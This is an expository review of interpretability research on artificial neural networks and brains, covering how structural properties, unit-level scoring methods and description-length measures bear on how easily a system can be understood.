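# Structural properties that make a system interpretable: modularity, linearity and noise

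## What makes a system easy or hard to interpret

Interpretability is how easily an observer can find a short, correct description of a system's inner workings that predicts what the system does, even after someone changes one of its parts. The term is used mostly in research on artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, but it also applies to brains, cells and proteins. Some of these systems are easier to understand than others, and researchers have not settled which structural properties explain the difference.

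Describing how a system works takes more than stating what it is for. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a supermarket cash register and the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. At the level of computation, the register adds. At the level of algorithm, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries to the next column. At the level of implementation, it does this with mechanical parts or silicon circuits. Interpretability concerns the algorithm and the implementation.

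The meaning of "interpretability" varies between fields. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) points out that AI researchers want to know how a network's components contribute to its output, whereas neuroscientists want the components to correspond to brain areas or phenomena. The definition above is closer to the AI usage but does not exclude brains.

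Much of the difficulty in interpreting a system comes from the requirement that the description be compact. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network consists of millions of numbers. A printout of those numbers would be a complete and correct description, but nobody could learn from reading it how the network distinguishes cats from dogs. An alternative is to describe the network's architecture, objective and learning rule. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses that option and notes that the description would also have to include the training data, which are far from compact. Such a description also doesn't let an observer predict, without running the experiment,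 what will happen when someone cuts a particular connection.

A compact description can still be hard to understand. Minified JavaScript, stripped of its spacing and meaningful names, is shorter than the original code but harder to read. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Nina uses this example to argue that a readable description must also be divided sensibly into reusable parts. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats the link between short and understandable descriptions as a conjecture, based on the intuition that the regularities a model exploits are often the ones people use to understand the same task.

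### Units, weights, features and circuits

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied a network that draws a single picture, a skull, and is small enough to examine in full. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²). Its outputs are three numbers that set the pixel's colour. Running the network once for every pixel produces the image.

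The units, or artificial neurons, lie between the inputs and the outputs. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, the strength of that connection, then adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. For a unit that receives only x and y, the activation is f(w₁x + w₂y). If f is a bell curve and w₂ is zero, the activation is the same at equal distances to the left and right of the centre line, so this one unit can make a picture symmetric. If f is a sine, the unit produces stripes. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the activations change from input to input.

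Because the input is only a position, an observer can display any unit's activation at every pixel as an image. Some images mark the eyes of the skull, others the nose or the mouth. A feature is a property of the input that a system represents in this way. One unit or many together may represent a feature, and a unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour, such as drawing the mouth. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights through a range of values, and in the skull network one weight changes the height of the mouth. An observer with a good description of the mouth circuit could have predicted this effect before changing the weight, as the definition of interpretability requires.

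### Four sources of difficulty

An observer may fail to understand a system because of the system's structure, the complexity of the task or domain it has learned, the observer's access to the system, or the observer's tools.

The skull network gives unusually clean evidence that structure matters by itself, because it exists in two versions that draw effectively the same skull. The original came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 candidates at a time, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and the wiring. Kumar and colleagues made the copy by recasting the same arrangement of units in regular layers, filling it with random weights and training it by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The evolved network shows left-right symmetry from its early layers onward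 and builds the picture from only 24 distinct patterns, while the copy has 12 layers of patchwork and becomes symmetric only at the output. Varying single weights in the evolved network mostly produces orderly changes, such as making the skull wink, but in the copy it produces distortions with no evident meaning. Task, output, access and viewing method are the same for both, so the difference has to come from the weights. The evidence is narrow, however, because it covers only a few small pictures, order was judged largely by eye, and the extension to large language models rests mostly on analogy.

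Task complexity limits how short a good description of a system can be. Lillicrap and Kording note that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out rules that carry a lot of information. A network that plays Go well must hold that information, however neatly it is built. They also report that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions. Researchers disagree about whether any alternative to large matrices of weights would be clearer on equally hard tasks.

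*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) addresses the same point experimentally, using small networks trained on an easy and a hard task drawn from two standard image collections. Randomising the connections while keeping the sign of each weight barely changed accuracy on the easy task, so a description of that network could omit most of the exact connection strengths. However, the study defines complexity by how much disturbing a trained network's weights harms its performance, so its measure of the task also depends on the network.

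The clearest advantage of artificial networks over brains is access. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that researchers can readily observe and alter the internal states of an artificial network, which they cannot do with a brain. (Outsiders often lack this access to commercial models, because the owners let them see only the outputs.) But access is not enough for understanding. Kar and colleagues remark that people still call artificial networks black boxes despite having full access to every component. Similarly, He and colleagues note that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not sufficient to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

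### How the wrong tools make a system look opaque

How easy a system is to interpret depends partly on what the observer counts as a unit, and a bad choice can make the system much harder to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Like other current language models, it contains blocks called MLPs. Each block spreads its input over a large number of units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and then mixes the results into a shorter list of numbers. Earlier comparisons had used that shorter list, the block's output, to represent the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the units' activations before the mixing.

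They tested subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the model's parts by estimated influence, kept the top ones as a circuit, and replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuit was faithful if the model still preferred the right verb. A second test removed the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared. Circuits built from activations instead of outputs were about 100 times smaller at the same quality. A better method for estimating influence shrank them further, to around 200 units for a nearly perfect score. That matched the circuits obtained with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

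Arora and colleagues hypothesize that individual units have a meaning that the mixed numbers lack because the nonlinear function acts on each unit alone. The sentences came from four simple templates, and they concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. Still, the model, the task and the access were the same in both measurements. A researcher who had seen only the outputs would have overestimated the density of the model's structure by a factor of a hundred.

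Dividing a system into finer units can make it harder to interpret. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model handles a counting task involved in breaking lines of text. Discrete features described the computation but split it into many pieces. Describing the same activations as a manifold, a smooth curved shape, gave a simpler account. The paper uses the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity observers face when they miss structure that is present. It describes its result as an existence proof more than a general recipe.

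All four kinds of difficulty are easy to confuse because each leaves the observer with a long, messy description. In the skull networks, for example, the trained copy may be orderly in a way that would show only if its units were combined differently. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely. The copy contains fine, arbitrary patterns that bear little resemblance to a skull, and its disorder persisted both when they recombined the units by principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, and when they changed many weights at once along random directions. These checks make hidden order less likely but do not rule it out, since nobody can try every way of analyzing the network. Tools can also make a network look more interpretable than it is. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports in its title that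 some scores fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

### Structural properties that might help

Lillicrap and Kording raised the possibility that brains are easier to understand than artificial networks because they are strongly modular, approximately linear or highly noisy. If so, they added, researchers should be precise about which factors make the task doable. Sparse connections are another property that could make a system easier to understand.

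A system is modular if it divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes modularity in the wiring, where groups of units are more densely connected internally than to each other, from functional modularity, where different parts do different jobs. Räuker and colleagues say modularity is attractive because an observer can analyse the parts separately. For example, 100 units form 4,950 pairs that might interact. If the units fall into ten modules of ten, an observer has 450 pairs of units within modules and 45 pairs of modules to check, or 495 relations in total.

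Sparse connections, where most weights are exactly zero, simplify the relations between units. A unit with ten incoming connections has only ten possible direct influences, while a unit in a dense network may have thousands. Räuker and colleagues report that researchers can sometimes remove almost 99 per cent of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance. However, they also cite a study which found that pruning networks in this way made the individual units no easier to interpret.

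Linearity can describe a system's representations or its computation. A linear representation encodes a feature as a direction in activation space and the feature's strength as the distance along that direction, so an observer can measure or change the feature with simple arithmetic. This is harder when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. Computation is approximately linear when the effect of changing several inputs together is close to the sum of the effects of changing each alone. To learn what 20 units do when each can be on or off, an observer might need to test all 1,048,576 combinations. If the effects add up, one baseline and 20 single changes are enough.

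Noise, the last of the four properties, affects how many measurements are needed. Measurement noise is random error added by the recording, and intrinsic noise is randomness in the system's own activity. When errors are independent, halving the error of an average takes four times as many repetitions, so a less noisy system needs fewer measurements. It is therefore odd that Lillicrap and Kording list high noise among the things that might make brains easier to interpret, and they give no reason for including it. One possible reason is that if a system's units are unreliable, its behaviour cannot depend on the fine detail of any one of them, so an observer can safely ignore that detail.

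These are hypotheses. The arithmetic above shows only how much work each property could save if a system had it and nothing else got worse as a result. Barez and colleagues say the field's core assumptions, including linear representation and superposition, have not yet been rigorously proven. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as open questions whether sparsity is the right proxy for interpretability and whether anyone can train networks that are interpretable by default with little loss of performance.

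## Scoring single units, and what comparisons of many models found

One way to learn which structural properties aid interpretability is to score many systems on it and see what the high-scoring ones have in common. Much of this work scores one unit at a time, in the hope that knowing what each unit responds to will let an observer work out the circuits. The approach suits vision because people can quickly see whether a set of pictures has a common theme.

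### The forced-choice test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people can predict what activates a unit. In most of the networks studied, a unit is a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in an image. The unit's activation is the detector's average response over all positions.

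To build a trial, the researchers ranked photographs from ImageNet by how strongly each one activated the unit. On one side of the screen, a participant saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly, and on the other side, nine that activated it weakly. Between them were two more photographs, the queries, one from each end of the ranking. The participant had to choose the query that activated the unit strongly. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

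The participants were crowd workers, and nobody told them what to look for. They practised on at least five trials and learned after every trial whether they had been right. Each then did 40 real trials, mixed with five obvious ones included to identify people who weren't paying attention. Thirty people judged each unit. The reference images were photographs in one version of the test and synthetic images in the other. A program makes the synthetic images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The queries were photographs in both versions.

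The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They also differed in architecture and in training data, which ranged from about one million to 400 million images. One had undergone adversarial training, which helps a network resist small image changes designed to fool it. The researchers tested 767 units and collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

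With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent on all nine networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below it. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent but was unrelated to these scores. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested enough units to detect a gap of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so they could have missed a smaller effect of network size or training data.

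The adversarially trained network had an advantage only with synthetic images. With those, it clearly beat the same architecture with ordinary training, as well as every other network except GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had suggested that adjusting pixels to raise an activation in an ordinary network tends to produce patterns that mean nothing to people, and that a robust network has fewer such patterns. If so, the training improved the synthetic images more than the units themselves. Even for this network, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did.

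The scores of 80 per cent depend heavily on the choice of queries. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the reference images but took the queries from less extreme points in the ranking, first the 99th percentile of activation (and its counterpart at the weak end), then the 95th and the 85th. Scores dropped sharply at the first step, and with synthetic references they fell nearly to chance. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy with the less extreme queries.

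This harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to something different in moderately activating images than in the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the distribution of a unit's activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly towards high values. They show this for 15 units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder test. A unit could also have such a distribution and still respond strongly to one feature and moderately to another.

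The researchers used the data to test whether activation sparsity predicts how interpretable a unit is, since a unit that is rarely active might respond to something narrow and therefore easy to recognise. They measured sparsity both as the share of positions at which a channel was inactive and as the share of images for which the whole channel was inactive. Neither measure predicted the scores to any useful degree. However, the test compared units in networks that had not been trained to be sparse, so it does not show what such training would do.

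A person can also answer correctly while misunderstanding what the unit detects. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the photographs that most activate a feather detector would probably show birds. Someone who mistakes the unit for a bird detector will usually still pick the right query.

### Replacing the participants

Human testing is expensive. This experiment cost about $12,000, and scoring all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses. The automated alternatives use programs that estimate how similar two images are.

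Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an interpretability index. For a unit u, take the M images that activate it most, x₁ to x_M, and compare them with one another:

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

They used M = 5. A unit scores high if its top images look alike. The factor in front only sets the scale, which is arbitrary. They mainly measured the similarity, sim, with LPIPS, which compares the activations two images produce in a separate, already trained image network.

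To test whether LPIPS matches human judgement, Klindt and colleagues simulated the forced-choice test with a program that used LPIPS to pick the query most similar to any one of the nine strongly activating references. Its agreement with the human participants reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only for early layers of one network, a ResNet-50. The team therefore restricted their further analysis of artificial networks to an early layer. The check supports the similarity measure, but it supports the index only indirectly because the index involves no queries.

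A closer imitation of the human test came from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score, or MIS, compares both queries with both sets of references. Call the strongly activating references E₊ and the weakly activating ones E₋, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a query q to the images in a set E. For the strongly activating query q₊ and the weakly activating query q₋, the program computes

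Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ is how much more the first query resembles the strong set than the weak one, and Δ₋ is the same quantity for the second query. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns α(Δ₊ − Δ₋) into a probability p of choosing correctly. If Δ₊ and Δ₋ are equal, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. If α(Δ₊ − Δ₋) is 2, p is about 0.88. A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 trials. Only α needs fitting, and 5 per cent of the human-scored units were enough to fit it. The similarity measure, DreamSim, had already been adjusted to human judgements of which images look alike.

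Across units, the MIS correlated at 0.80 with the human scores. The human scores are noisy because each unit got only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82. They then tested the MIS's predictions with 236 new participants, using the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. People did best on the high-MIS units and worst on the low-MIS units, with randomly chosen units in between. The MIS is therefore a good substitute for the forced-choice test with extreme queries, and it has the same limits.

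### A survey of 835 networks

Because scoring no longer required people, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, and the networks differed mainly in their worst units. Those with the widest spread of scores had a distinct group of units that scored close to chance.

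More accurate networks tended to score lower. The correlation was about −0.5 to −0.6, so accuracy statistically accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in scores between networks. The 2023 comparison had found no such relation with photographs, but it covered only nine networks.

A similar pattern appeared during the training of a single ResNet-50. Its average MIS was above chance before training, when many units responded to colour. It rose to around 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined over the remaining 99 while accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns to detect simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces these detectors with ones for more complicated things. Some of the units whose scores fell most fit this explanation, but they offer it as a hypothesis. If it is right,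 accurate networks score low partly because of what their units have to detect, which would reflect the task's complexity more than an untidy structure.

A wider layer has more units, so it has less need for superposition and might contain fewer polysemantic units. Wider layers did score higher in the survey, with a correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for one common type of normalisation layer. These figures come from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hides most of the scatter. Width also varies with depth, and deeper layers scored higher over most of a network's length. The 835 networks differ in many respects, so the survey can only suggest that width helps.

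### Changing how a network is trained

Stronger evidence about causes comes from training the same architecture in different ways. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, did this with another set of automated scores. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the images that most activate a unit and crops each to the part responsible. A large pretrained vision model then converts each crop into a vector, in such a way that images with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. For n crops with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the unit's clarity is the average similarity over all pairs:

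clarity = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The idea is the same as in Klindt and colleagues' index, but the similarity measure depends more on what the images depict.

A second score measures polysemanticity. A clustering program divides the crops into two groups, and summing the vectors in each group gives A and B. The score is 1 − cos(A, B), which is high when the two groups show different things. A third score, redundancy, is the average of each unit's similarity to the other unit most like it. In studies with more than 200 crowd workers, the computed scores for clarity, polysemanticity and similarity correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74, after the researchers excluded participants who did badly on control questions.

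Dreyer and colleagues first compared well-known pretrained networks, using the last layer before the output. Units in vision transformers were less clear than those in convolutional ResNets. The narrow ResNet18 had more polysemantic units, and the larger ResNet101 had more redundant ones. A ResNet50 trained longer and to higher accuracy had clearer units than the standard version, the opposite of what the survey of 835 networks would suggest.

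The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. The survey averaged over nearly all layers, but a well-trained network has its units for particular classes in the last layer. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. The standard ResNet50 has a unit for mop-like texture, which it uses for both the dog and mops, while the better-trained network has a unit for the dog alone. Pictures of one breed resemble each other more than a mixture of dogs and mops does, so the dog unit should get the higher clarity score. But the other unit can be described just as briefly, as "mop-like texture". Scores based on the similarity of top images are likely to be lower for abstract units, even when those units are easy to describe.

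Dropout, which adds noise during training by setting a random fraction of activations to zero at each step, had mixed effects in the training experiments. Across eight runs with dropout and eight without, it made units in the network VGG-13 clearer but also more redundant. It hardly changed two ResNets.

The other intervention was an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the activations to the error that training reduces, and so pushes many activations to zero. It improved every score, making units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Because the researchers changed the sparsity themselves, this is better evidence for activation sparsity than the missing correlation in the forced-choice data is against it. But the user studies covered ordinary pretrained networks, and nobody tested whether people find the units of the sparsely trained networks easier to understand.

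### Describing monkey neurons in words

A picture score doesn't describe the unit. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) produced short verbal descriptions of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and tested them by making new images. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first cortical stage of vision, and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage.

Monkeys can't be shown a million photographs, so Lad and colleagues used "digital twins", artificial networks fitted to recordings from real neurons to predict how each would respond to any image. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and took the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted response for each neuron. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for every selected image, then condensed each set of captions into a description of what drives or suppresses the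 neuron. One V4 neuron, for example, was described as selective for a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

Descriptions often omitted a feature's position, size or angle in the image, so the researchers let a program shift, rescale and rotate each picture to get the most extreme response. As a control, they did the same with random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture passed a threshold in the range of responses to natural photographs. The rows on suppression leave out neurons with too little baseline activity to suppress.

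| Area and aim | Threshold | Pictures made from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, drive the neuron | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppress the neuron | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, drive the neuron | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppress the neuron | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

This is a more demanding test than choosing between two photographs, because the description alone must contain enough information to produce an effective image. The main limitation is that the twins predicted the responses, and Lad and colleagues did not show the new pictures to monkeys. They also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded 48 per cent of the recorded V4 neurons and 16 per cent of those in V1. The excluded neurons may well be harder to describe. If so, 96.1 per cent is too optimistic for V4 as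 a whole, and the successes amount to about half of the V4 neurons recorded. The captioning model, the image generator and the twins also learned from similar kinds of photographs, so some of their agreement may have little to do with the monkey. The control with random photographs shows that this similarity does not explain the whole result.

The weak result for suppression in V1 is odd, because V1 neurons are the best understood in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists describe them with Gabor functions, short formulas for a striped patch with a given angle and stripe width. Lad and colleagues think language, or current image generators, may be too coarse to capture such properties. A neuron that is hard to describe in words can still have a short mathematical description.

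### Distributed codes, weak activations and connections

The forced-choice test assumes that each feature has its own unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. If the system spreads a feature over many units, each may score poorly even though the feature is easy to recognise.

Klindt and colleagues looked for such features in an early ResNet-50 layer. They grouped similar patterns of activation with a standard clustering method and treated each group's direction in activation space as if it were a unit. These directions scored higher on the interpretability index than the single units did. The researchers also added the activations of two units, a and b, and computed the gain over the better of the two:

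synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Synergy was negative for most pairs, because mixing two unrelated units makes the result harder to interpret. It was positive for a sizeable fraction, including some pairs whose activations were uncorrelated, and units with low scores could gain the most.

Klindt and colleagues then repeated the clustering on three brain datasets. The first had recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area for recognising objects, and the second had recordings from 159 neurons in a macaque face area. The third had brain scans of eight people who each viewed at least 9,000 photographs. When a program took the forced-choice test, clusters scored higher than single units in all three datasets. Some of this advantage may come from averaging out measurement noise, which affects a single neuron more than a group. Measurement noise can't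 explain the advantage in the artificial network, where the recording is exact. The scans provide little evidence about single neurons, because each unit is a small cube of tissue containing many neurons.

These results are compatible with the success of the verbal descriptions, because a neuron may have a describable preference at the extremes of its range even if a combination of neurons follows a recognisable feature more closely. Some methods of combining units may not help, however. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the MIS to two kinds of sparse autoencoder on vision networks and found no systematic improvement over the original layers, though they called this a first exploratory analysis.

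Weak activations are a separate problem. People's performance had already dropped sharply for activations between a unit's 1st and 99th percentiles, a range that by definition covers 98 per cent of images. The index and the clarity score use only the top images, and the verbal descriptions come from 30 photographs out of 1.2 million. But later layers also receive the moderate activations, and the network's output may depend on them.

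The formulas also contain no connection weights. They cover what activates a unit but not what the rest of the network does with the activation, so even high scores for every unit would not let an observer predict the effect of removing a part. Dreyer and colleagues encountered this problem in a network for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Using SemanticLens, they found units that responded to sticking plasters, rulers and reddened skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the last layer before the output, but the network stayed highly sensitive to all three. A red tint still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 per cent. Presumably other units carried the same information. They had trained this network with the sparsity penalty that had improved all the unit scores, but it became much less sensitive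 only after they retrained it on images with the distractions added.

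## Comparing whole systems fairly

Scores for single units leave out the connections between them, so comparing whole systems requires other measures. For a fair comparison, both systems should do the same task, because the task's complexity limits how short an explanation can be. They should also perform equally well, since a network that does a task badly may be simple only because it doesn't handle the difficult cases. The observer needs equal access to both systems and has to apply the same explanation method with the same effort. Effort matters because the shortest explanation found so far is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible one, so a system that a large team has studied for years can look simpler than one that somebody examined for an afternoon.

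### How the choice of method can reverse a ranking

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. Before and after the last phase of training, they made heat maps of the parts of each X-ray that most influenced a network's answer. They measured the overlap between each pair of maps by dividing the area both maps marked by the area at least one marked. With a method called LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had more stable explanations than DenseNet201, with an average overlap of 0.777 against 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, a related method, DenseNet201 had the more stable explanations, with 0.690 against 0.643.

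Both comparisons used the same networks and X-rays. Elangovan and Ting also used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points in training, so changes in the networks' answers can't explain the reversal. A researcher who had tried only one method would have reported its ranking as a fact about the networks. However, the overlap measures only whether a map is stable, not whether it is correct.

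Using the same tool on both systems can still be unfair if the tool suits one of them better. The logit lens takes the activations at an intermediate layer of a language model and converts them into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word), using the model's own final step. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. Judged by this tool, GPT-2 looks much easier to interpret. Belrose and colleagues then fitted a small correction to each layer, replacing the activations h with Ah + b before the final step. With A and b fitted by the same procedure for each model, the predictions improved greatly in every model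 family they tested. A fairer comparison therefore uses the same fitting procedure on each model, even though the fitted tools will differ.

### Running a model by hand

A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output for a given input. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability with 1,000 people recruited online. They analysed answers from the 930 who passed an attention check and reported making a real effort.

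Each participant worked with three models: a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the inputs; a logistic regression, a linear model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results; and a neural network with three hidden units. For the last two, participants filled in the arithmetic on a worksheet. They then saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new answer without a blank worksheet to redo the calculation. The data were synthetic and simple enough that every model classified them perfectly, which kept performance equal. Guessing would be right half the time on either question.

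| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The network's 54 per cent was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. On the original input, the small gap between the network and the logistic regression could also be due to chance.

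Slack and colleagues proposed counting the operations a model performs on an input as a substitute for testing people. A simplified hand count shows how quickly this number grows. A path through five questions in a decision tree takes 5 comparisons. A linear model with 20 inputs takes 40 operations: 20 multiplications and 20 additions, including one for the constant. In a network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, each hidden unit performs the same 40 operations as the linear model, for a total of 400. Each hidden unit then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, adding 10 more. The output unit needs 10 multiplications and 10 additions, bringing the total to 430. The software that Slack and colleagues used counts 17 operations for the five-question path, because it also includes fetching a value and checking whether the path has ended at each question.

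Participants took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The counts for the logistic regressions and the networks did not overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from that of model type.

Simulatability is a flawed measure of interpretability because someone can do all of a model's arithmetic correctly and learn nothing about why it works. It also concerns only one input at a time. Suppose a model should answer "yes" when at least 11 of its 20 yes-or-no inputs are "yes". A linear model does this in 40 operations, while a decision tree never needs more than 20 questions, so the tree is easier by operation count. But the complete tree has 352,716 end points, whereas the linear model has 20 equal weights and a threshold, and its rule fits in one sentence. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues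 (2026) tested 16 supposedly interpretable methods on 216 datasets and chose not to compare interpretability across model types, using sparsity only for linear models and tree size only for trees.

### The length of an explanation

Description length does apply across types of model, at least in principle. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* divides the cost of an explanation into two parts, both in bits:

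total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are the information someone would have to add to turn the explanation's predictions into the model's real outputs.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers. Explanation A is 2,000 bits long and predicts 90 per cent of them, and explanation B is 6,000 bits long and predicts 99 per cent. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of the answers, correcting it takes about −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per answer, which is 0.47 for A and 0.08 for B. Including corrections, A needs about 2,470 bits and B about 6,080 for 1,000 answers, but for 100,000 answers A needs about 48,900 and B only 14,080. A researcher comparing two systems therefore has to fix the number of cases in advance, or else fix the accuracy and compare only the explanations' lengths, as researchers do when they count the connections in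 the smallest circuit that reaches a given loss.

A description's length also depends on how it is encoded. If a network has 10,000 weights of 8 bits each, a plain list takes 80,000 bits. If only 100 of the weights are not zero, listing just those takes 2,200 bits, with 14 bits for each weight's position and 8 for its value. Measured by the plain list, this network is no simpler than a dense one of the same size. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), which discusses models in cognitive neuroscience, says the main limitation of the approach is the need to choose a class of models and an encoding scheme. The choice is even harder for explanations meant for people, because an explanation's length depends on what its reader already knows.

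Researchers also disagree about what to describe. Sparse autoencoders give short descriptions of a network's activations, and other methods give short descriptions of the weights that matter on a particular input. Neither describes the computation itself, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) lists a general measure of computational simplicity as an open problem. There is some evidence that shorter descriptions go with better understanding. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) cites work in which researchers proved formal guarantees about a model and found that better understanding led to shorter proofs.

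### Systems with a known answer

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they know the mechanism the system was built to use. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. InterpBench is a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers with known mechanisms. In principle, researchers could build the same mechanism into two networks with different structures and compare how easy it is to find in each.

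In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such systems to test a common measure of faithfulness. They took the known circuits from ten InterpBench tasks and four circuits that earlier researchers had traced in ordinary language models. They then made altered copies of each circuit by swapping some of its parts for others, which kept all the circuits for a task the same size. To compute the faithfulness score, a researcher replaces all signals from outside the circuit and compares the resulting output probabilities with the intact model's. As a check, Geng and colleagues counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts.

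When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits first in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of InterpBench pairs, depending on the task. For circuits that four automatic search methods had found in the ordinary language models, the figure was 13.2 to 24.4 per cent. When the signals were replaced with zeros instead, the score misranked 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered copy on one InterpBench task. The circuits it wrongly ranked first matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the ones it ranked second.

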